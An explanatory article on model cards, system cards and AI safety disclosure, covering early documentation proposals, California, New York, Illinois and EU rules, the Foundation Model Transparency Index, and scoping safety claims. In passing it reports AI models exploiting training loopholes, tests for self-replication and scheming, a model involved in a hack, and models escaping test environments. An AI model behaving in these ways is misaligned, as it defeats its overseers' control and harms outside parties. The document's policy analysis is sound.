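# Model Cards and Scoped Safety Claims: What Published Safety Reports Can Establish About Deployed AI Systems

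## What model cards and related documents are

A model card is a short, structured document that describes a trained machine-learning model's intended use, test results and limits. The model's developers publish it, often on the model's download page. A system card is a longer report on a model, its safeguards and the setting in which people will use it. Developers usually publish it when they release the model, and some call it a model report. Laws now require some developers to publish such documents, but the formats began as voluntary proposals, mostly from researchers at a few large companies.

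### Models, systems and tests

A model is a large file of numbers, learned from data, plus the code that runs it. A customer who opens an app is almost always using a deployed system, which combines the model with the provider's standing instructions for every conversation, filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and rules about who may have an account. Two products with the same model inside can behave quite differently, so the results of testing a model may not apply to a product that uses it.

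A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm. Developers can build safeguards into a model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, or add them outside it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator released in 2023, lists several safeguards outside the model. The chatbot ChatGPT declines to write prompts for some sensitive images, and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) screen incoming prompts.

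Models also change over time. Developers save a model's state at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. A snapshot is a fixed, uniquely named version that users can call. Many customers call only an alias, a stable product name that the provider can point to different snapshots. A developer might test a checkpoint in June, release a later one as a snapshot in August, and move the alias to a newer snapshot in October, all under one product name.

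A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort testers use to draw out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. Outside experts looking for dangerous behaviour found the raw model hard to use, so the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concentrates on versions trained further to follow instructions. If the experts had found no dangerous behaviour in the raw model, that would mostly have reflected their difficulty in using it.

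### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Three proposals for such documents appeared within about a year. In one of them, *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed a similar datasheet for datasets, the collections of examples from which models learn. It is a list of questions in seven groups: why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the answers, because they wanted dataset makers to think while writing. They also cautioned that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains, a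 limit that later readers of such documents often forget.

A model card documents a trained model, much as a datasheet documents a dataset. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, presented the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* at a conference in January 2019, and people usually date it to that year. They were responding to a series of failures that were discovered only after products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and collaborators later tested three commercial gender classifiers, which were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% on darker-skinned women, as summarised by Gebru and colleagues.

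An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap like that. Suppose nine in ten test photos show people on whom a classifier errs 1% of the time, and the rest show people on whom it errs 33% of the time. The overall error rate is 4.2%, which looks low. The main requirement of a model card is therefore that developers report results separately by group, by condition (such as camera or lighting), and by combination of groups, since a model can do acceptably on women as a whole and on darker-skinned people as a whole while doing badly on darker-skinned women.

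The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. The paper includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What belongs there | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Foreseen uses and users, and uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing images to blind people; unsuitable for judging emotion |
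| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may alter performance | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | The test part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
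| Training data | The same detail where possible, or at least the mix of groups | The training part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by factor and by combination of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Whatever the other sections leave out | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

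The detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for any other group, and it missed a larger share of men's real smiles than of women's. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that finds fun moments in a photo album but might not suit a diverse audience.

Their other example is the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The testers inserted identity words into toxic and harmless template sentences, then measured how well the scores separated the two kinds for each word. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly across identity words. The card for version 1 would have misled readers about version 5, so the paper recommends an updated card with each release.

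The same paper acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The researchers doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or not. They wanted cards to be used alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper by IBM researchers, proposes a document called a FactSheet that describes a whole AI service, meaning a function that customers call over a network. A speech translation service, for example, may use one model to recognise words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. Documents about the individual components cannot establish whether the service is safe, because safe components can form an unsafe system, and a careful designer can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components.

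Arnold and colleagues modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer attests that its product meets a standard. They recognised that because the supplier does the testing, it can choose metrics and test conditions that make its product look good. They proposed standardising the tests precisely enough for customers to reproduce them, which might avoid the cost of compulsory third-party testing. Their two sample FactSheets, for fingerprint verification and for trending topics on social media, describe fictional services.

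### From model cards to system cards

The name "system card" comes from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that shows a system's components, how they interact and how data moves between them. *Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 paper on documentation for companies that build on others' models, also credits Meta with formalising the idea. The pilot card covered the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that system cards are needed because the same model, such as an image classifier, can be used to flag harmful posts or to recommend posts, and a card for the model alone would not distinguish these uses. Meta also conceded that system cards go out of date because the systems change constantly, and suggested adding time stamps.

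Developers of large language models had stronger reasons to take up the format. A smile detector has one task, and its makers can list the groups to test it on. But people can type anything into a language model, and whether harm follows depends a good deal on how the model is deployed. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, quotes OpenAI as telling the agency that a system's impacts depend on use, context and real-world interactions, and on mitigations such as "use policies, access controls, and monitoring for abuse".

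The other reason was that a model's abilities could themselves be dangerous. A 2019-style card reports how often a model gets its task wrong, and has no obvious place for harm that a model could do by getting a task right. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to probe GPT-4 on weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares an early version with few safety mitigations against the version at launch, which shows roughly what the mitigations changed. It also excludes custom fine-tuning and image inputs, and labels its sample answers as cherry-picked.

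The list of dangers has grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) calls for more work on measuring self-improvement, autonomy and scheming (roughly, covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend). Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared documents from five leading developers and found wide differences in emphasis. OpenAI's GPT-5 document had the most extensive safety tests, including outside red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system misbehave) and tests for biological risk and deception. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 document went furthest into the behaviour of the system as a whole, including how it acts as an agent and exploits loopholes in training. Meta's Llama 4 document covered environmental footprint and community governance.

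Longer documents have not always provided more information. NTIA noted that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, while the card for Llama 2 described it only as a new mix of public data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction. Google published a card for its PaLM 2 model but nothing for Bard, the chat service that ran on it. When a topic is missing, readers cannot tell whether the developer lacks the information or chose to withhold it.

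### Four things that can be true of a claim

A safety claim is a published statement that a system is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. For example, a hypothetical company might claim, "Our assistant refuses 98% of requests for help with violent crime."

At a minimum, the company has made the claim in a public document under its own name, so critics can hold the company to it. From the claim alone, a reader learns what the company is willing to assert, but nothing yet about the assistant.

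The card may also report evidence for the claim. Suppose it adds that testers sent 1,000 prompts to the 3 March snapshot with the input filter on, and that a judge model (a model used to grade another model's answers) counted 980 refusals. Readers can then question the evidence, for example by asking whether the judge model counts a reply as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then helps anyway. But they still have only the company's word that the test took place and produced that result.

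If the company releases the prompts, grading instructions and settings, and keeps the March snapshot available, others can repeat the test. If a university laboratory does so and counts 976 refusals, readers no longer have to take the company's word for the figure. The figure may still be a poor measure. If all 1,000 prompts are blunt requests in English, anyone who repeats the test will get a similarly high refusal count without learning how the assistant handles disguised requests or requests in Portuguese.

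Last, the claim may apply to the system that users reach now. In June the company points its alias to a new snapshot and loosens the filter, which had been blocking crime novelists. The same prompts now draw 910 refusals from the live product. The laboratory's result for the March snapshot is still correct, but the published sentence about "our assistant" has become false. A scope statement, the part of a claim that specifies which system was tested and under what conditions, would have kept the sentence true of the March system, but it could not have shown how the June system would behave.

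Each of these four does not always depend on the ones before it. For example, the live assistant might refuse 98% of such requests even though the company has published no evidence. The nine sections of the 2019 card deal mainly with stating claims and supporting them. Mitchell and colleagues also asked for test data that third parties can obtain, which helps others repeat the tests. Their format includes a version number and advice to update the card, which help readers check whether it still describes the product in use.

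### How developers have used the format

Two early studies compared model documentation with the 2019 proposal. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 study of 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models; 24 model cards from the code-sharing site GitHub; 28 from companies; and, for comparison, 30 GitHub documents that did not mention model cards. The researchers turned the proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions about what each document contained. For 18 of the 22, fewer than half of the documents contained the information. About 32% named uses to avoid and 35% discussed ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% described how the developers had measured or dealt with an ethical problem.

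Those figures are generous because the raters checked whether a topic was present, not whether the content was right. They had first tried to judge quality but could not agree reliably. They counted one card as describing its model's intended inputs because it called the model a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which leaves unclear whether the model can handle tweets as well as newspapers. The label "model card" by itself made little difference to how much a document covered. Hugging Face puts the label on every model's page, yet documents there covered about as much as those from GitHub developers who had never adopted the format. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format, covered more.

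Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied model cards at a much larger scale in *What's documented in AI?*, using software that detected sections by keyword. Of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, 32,111 had a card. That is 42.8%, although the paper's text gives 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
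|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

So developers mostly wrote about how they had built the model and seldom about how well it worked or where it failed. Even the small figure for environmental impact overstates how much developers wrote themselves, since automated model-building tools generated about 85% of those sections.

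Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards increase a model's use. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, at about 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were published, using 92 similar models that they left alone as a comparison group. For the 16 models whose cards were published in the week of 14 November 2022, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 models whose cards were published a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the earlier batch, but this is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the later batch included the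 same holiday. A good card may raise downloads, but with samples this small, nobody has yet shown that it does so reliably. The experiment did not test whether users understood the models any better.

Two later observational studies of the same point have different but compatible results. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models with publicly available weights and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card contained about safety and governance. Wu's team counted mostly content that helps programmers run a model, across a wide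 range of popularity, while Chae's team counted safety-related words among models that were all already popular. Neither study can show whether a card's content affects a model's popularity or the reverse.

Model cards are now common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 1.2 million on Hugging Face, covering 67% of models, with a median length of about 238 words. Among the 500 models in the study by Chae and colleagues, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. But *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited 14 widely used image and video generators and found no public card for several of the best known, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine. Only OpenAI's Sora models had card sections on child sexual abuse material. The audit covered only documents, so a company without a card may still have safeguards.

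The contents of the cards have changed less. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 requirements from ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks and checked ten cards against them. All ten explained data, training or results, but they hardly mentioned measures for security or privacy. Inconsistent headings also make cards hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in about a hundred documents, with information on usage alone under 97 headings. These problems hamper attempts to turn the contents into machine-readable inventories of a model's components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 such inventories from Hugging Face at an average of 54 out of 100, with model-card documentation among the weak parts.

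Most of this research counts what model cards include. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, also ran 500 popular models that classify the sentiment of a text. About 88% of model authors had overstated their models' performance in their cards, and 96% of the cards did not cover bias, risks and limitations. These figures come from one narrow task, but its public test sets make performance claims about as easy to check as they can be. Safety claims are harder to check. Chae and colleagues found that many cards included a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no test protocol, no observed failures and no account of the conditions in which its safety degrades, which left readers no way to begin checking.

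## Deciding what to publish: laws, codes and voluntary practice

What a developer must publish depends mostly on how much computing power went into its model and how much revenue it has. Three American states have disclosure laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The New York and Illinois laws start on January 1, 2027. European Union law adds duties for models offered there, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them.

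A law of this kind can require a developer to publish a document, include specified information in it, and let someone check it. A developer can fully meet the first two requirements without any outsider seeing a test.

### California's SB 53

The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company is a frontier developer only if it used that much computing itself, so the law does not cover a start-up that adapts someone else's model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

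Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A developer that already publishes a model card or system card can include all of this there instead of writing a separate document.

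"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The required contents do not include error rates by group, which were the main point of the 2019 model card, or tests for privacy leaks or for harm to vulnerable users, so any reporting of these is voluntary.

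The other public document, which only large developers owe, is a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing against them
- applying mitigations
- reviewing the assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
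- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- securing unreleased models against theft
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff follow the framework
- managing risks from the company's internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

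The law sets the topics a company's framework must cover and leaves the substance to the company. A framework with a very high threshold for danger could cover all ten topics as fully as one with a low threshold. The company also writes its own rule for when a modified model counts as new. The statute sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries in the transparency report and prescribes no particular test.

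Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

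### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought it close to California's law. The two states require frameworks and transparency reports with matching lists of contents, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. However, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it, so a vague framework that passes in California might not pass in New York.

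New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, but not the model's safety. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. They need the office's agreement to follow any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the usual three months. The department will also issue rules on safety and transparency, as Alston & Bird notes, so developers' duties may grow.

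Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, also follows California's model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) identifies it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. Most of it applies from January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed before the bill became law, requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims easier to verify. It also requires them to publish each audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. During 2027, the summaries must therefore cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Developers that already have a California framework will presumably use that one.

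### The European code

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that do not sign it must still comply with the Act.

The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that covers the model's architecture and size, distribution and licensing, intended and acceptable uses, training process, data sources, and the computing power and energy used. The form is much closer to an old-style model card than anything in the American laws, but it is not a public document, and the code only encourages publication. Regulators can request the form, and companies that build on the model receive parts of it. Separately, the Act requires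 providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this category starts at 10^25 operations, which Chae and colleagues note is a tenth of the Californian threshold. Signatories write a framework, and for each model they send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, documents the evaluations and mitigations behind that judgement, and describes how it intends the model to behave. Chan's March 2026 policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation, examines the requirement to describe intended behaviour. Signatories have to publish only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic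 risk.

| | What to publish | Specified content | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; transparency report | Ten topics; seven facts and four summaries | No required outside check |
| New York | The same | The same, with the framework "in detail" | No required audit; the regulator can add rules |
| Illinois | The same, with the framework from 2028; audit report | The same, with machine-readable summaries | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
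| EU code | Summaries, where needed for managing systemic risk | Documentation form; model report | The AI Office, which receives the model report |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in all these places on March 1, 2027. Its framework should already be on its website, and its New York disclosure statement should be on file. By March 1 it publishes a system card containing the seven facts and four summaries, with a machine-readable version of the summaries for Illinois, and sends its model report to the AI Office if it has signed the code. Every three months it sends internal-use summaries to an agency in each of the three states. In 2028 it hires an auditor. A company that trained a model with 10^24 operations would have no obligations to the three states under these laws, though it could still have to provide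 documentation under EU rules.

### Frameworks, risk reports and system cards

A framework is a set of conditional promises. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give a novice substantial help with making a pathogen, the company will not release it until certain safeguards are working. A system card describes one release, and might report that the company tested the model and found that it could not give a novice that much help.

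Readers need the framework to understand the card. Suppose a company raises its biology threshold in May, and its June card states that the new model falls below it. The same test results might have put the model above the April threshold. The June statement is true, but anyone who compares it with a card from before the change will think the new model is less dangerous than it is. A card should therefore name the version of the framework it applies. California's rule on publishing a justification for each material change to a framework at least lets readers notice that the threshold moved.

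A periodic risk report covers a company's overall risk at one date, including the risk from models that only its staff use. System cards tend to miss these models because employees may use a model for months before its release. The states require quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use, but the public cannot read them. A company that wants outsiders to know about its internal use has to publish a risk report voluntarily.

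### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which a working group advising the state based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues set out the argument at length in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If governments write detailed rules early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for evidence, serious harm may come first. The state therefore trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies verify the companies' claims, and the disclosures inform the next round of laws.

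SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a policy brief, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The statute supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents and reviews incident reports, but the law's publication and reporting sections give it no power to inspect a model or rerun a test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* recounts that California's working group recommended third-party audits and New York's original bill required them, but neither state's final law requires them.

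Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step, and they name three gaps. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies. It needs to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. And it needs a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of AI research and might speed it up enormously. (Some of the people involved have since changed jobs, as the report discloses: one of its 13 authors now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI.)

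The gap in incident reporting became visible in 2026, when an OpenAI model was involved in a hack that SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's definitions suggest why. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody can easily fall outside all of these categories.

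Eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, the state released recommendations that address all three gaps. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting, and have the power to cap the use of recursive self-improvement. The recommendations are not yet law. The governor had recently signed two narrower bills on who may verify or audit AI systems. Under one of them, SB 813, California is to certify independent verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

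### What companies disclose in practice

The broadest measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a company's flagship model, the model's properties and release, and its use and effects in the world. To satisfy an indicator on data, for example, a company might have to name its five main sources of licensed data. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. They had to gather the information themselves for six companies, using AI agents to help with the search and reviewing the agents' findings by hand. Companies could then respond to their scores and disclose more.

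The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average would be about 36. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the method, because the team changed the indicators and added companies it had not scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half its previous score.

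The Index found that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. SB 53 requires them to disclose none of this except a model's intended uses. The EU's form covers data and compute, but the answers go mostly to regulators and business customers. The new laws may therefore add little to public knowledge in these areas. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies, but this may be because more open companies were more likely to sign.

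The Index also found that companies ran many evaluations on their flagship models but often described the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

Cards from the leading developers have become long and frequent. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that summarises such documents as trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers. It lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 28,000 words. That is more than a hundred times the median for cards on Hugging Face, and would take nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The site also lists seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out a month apart. When releases are this frequent, the number of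 reports a company must publish depends largely on how it defines "substantially modified".

Some releases have had no card, or a late one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. SB 53 was not yet in force for any of these releases. It would now make a late card unlawful for any model above its computing-power threshold. Calling a release "experimental" would probably not exempt it, since the law counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it. The law does exempt access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might argue that a public preview qualifies. OpenAI's reason for GPT-4.1 would also need to rest on computing power, because the statute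 defines a frontier model that way and not by whether it is the company's most capable model.

Below the thresholds, practice is voluntary and patchy. Among the 500 popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied, 85.0% had an explicit licence but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The two can conflict when a developer forbids some uses in its policy but releases the model under a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use the model for any purpose. The researchers expect the licence will often override the policy in such cases, so a developer that wants its restrictions to be binding should write them into the licence. They also propose a model card template that covers which other models shaped the model, how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and how well that behaviour holds up in testing.

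### Cards for policymakers

Few legislators will read a 28,000-word document. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a brief by Brooks, Huang and Mace for the Aspen Strategy Group, proposed a short, plain-language card with six parts: the model's purpose, the origin of its data, its performance before and after deployment, its known limits and biases, its likely effects on society, and how it compares with foreign competitors. Under the proposal, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write a template for other agencies to adapt, and companies would adopt it voluntarily in return for public recognition.

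Their main example shows what a technical card can leave out. A model trained on data from LAION, a huge public collection of images and captions, had more than a million downloads in September 2024. The year before, a study had found child sexual abuse material in one of LAION's datasets. The model's card warned of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" and recommended a safety filter, but didn't mention the study. It also left out that the filter had caught only four of twelve harmful pairs in a check of 3,000 image-caption pairs.

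Rewriting a model card in plain language can remove information and introduce unsupported claims. In their brief, Brooks and colleagues rewrote part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1 for lay readers. Their version omits the 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data and adds that no humans manually monitored the training, which the passages they quote from Meta do not establish. A policymaker reading the simplified card would take that addition as Meta's own statement. Writers of such summaries should link each sentence to the passage in the full card that supports it.

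### Safetywashing

Critics of disclosure worry about safetywashing (by analogy with greenwashing), in which a company gains a reputation for safety by publishing documents about it, whether or not its systems are safe. A 28,000-word model card looks diligent, and few people will find out whether the tests it reports were any good. Publishing also costs less than delaying a release. If regulators and customers reward companies for the document, companies have less reason to spend money on safeguards.

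IBM's score of 95 on the Transparency Index measures disclosure, so an equally open company with a dangerous model could earn the same score. The finding that companies report many evaluations but few usable details of their methods is consistent with safetywashing, but also with haste or commercial secrecy.

Defenders of mandatory disclosure reasonably reply that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason. Defenders can also point to SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can be held liable for publishing a framework it doesn't follow. Even ARI, which considers the law too weak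 to be a national standard, accepts that it lets the public and independent experts criticise what companies do.

How well that reply works depends on how specific the documents are. A company can break a promise to "take appropriate measures" without anyone being able to prove it. If it promises to withhold a model that scores above a stated level on a named test, an employee, auditor or journalist who sees the score can tell whether it kept its word. SB 53 gives companies some reason to prefer the vaguer promise, since it leaves the wording to them and requires no outside check. ARI reports that Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough". When the state proposed going further in November 2026, the governor's announcement cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Such incidents may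 have influenced the proposal more than anything companies had published about themselves.

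## Writing a claim with its conditions and scope

"The model refused 94% of harmful prompts" is a descriptive claim. It reports a measurement that anyone with the prompts, the grading rules and the model can check. "The model is safe enough to release" is a normative claim, a judgement that the remaining danger is acceptable. A test result alone cannot settle that, because someone must also decide how many failures to tolerate and argue that the test resembles real use.

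SB 53 leaves the wording to the developer, who can report the 94% in a card and conclude that the safeguards are adequate without explaining why 94% is enough. A critic then cannot tell whether to dispute the figure, the limit or the test's resemblance to real use. Developers can address these points separately. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".

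In older safety-critical industries, a particular person or body makes that last judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls them the risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation expects risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop reducing it when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a normative claim names the risk owner and the limit they applied, critics have a specific decision to dispute.

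### Listing the claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for writing such claims. The researchers, computer scientists at Oxford, want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to require it of submitted papers. They object that the claims that most influence releases and regulation are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. Most of the procedure would work equally well in a system card.

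Authors first have to recognise when they are making a safety claim. Under the proposal, a claim is normative if authors use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a model is above or below a danger threshold or that safeguards are adequate. The rules apply to models above the computing-power thresholds in European or Californian law. They also apply to any paper that reports a test for weapons assistance, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result, so authors cannot avoid them by training a small but dangerous model.

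The researchers describe five common types of claim and what developers typically leave out.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on the HarmBench benchmark | Prompts, grading method, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to graders, reasons for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers during training, test code, the original checkpoint | The scoring model and test code |
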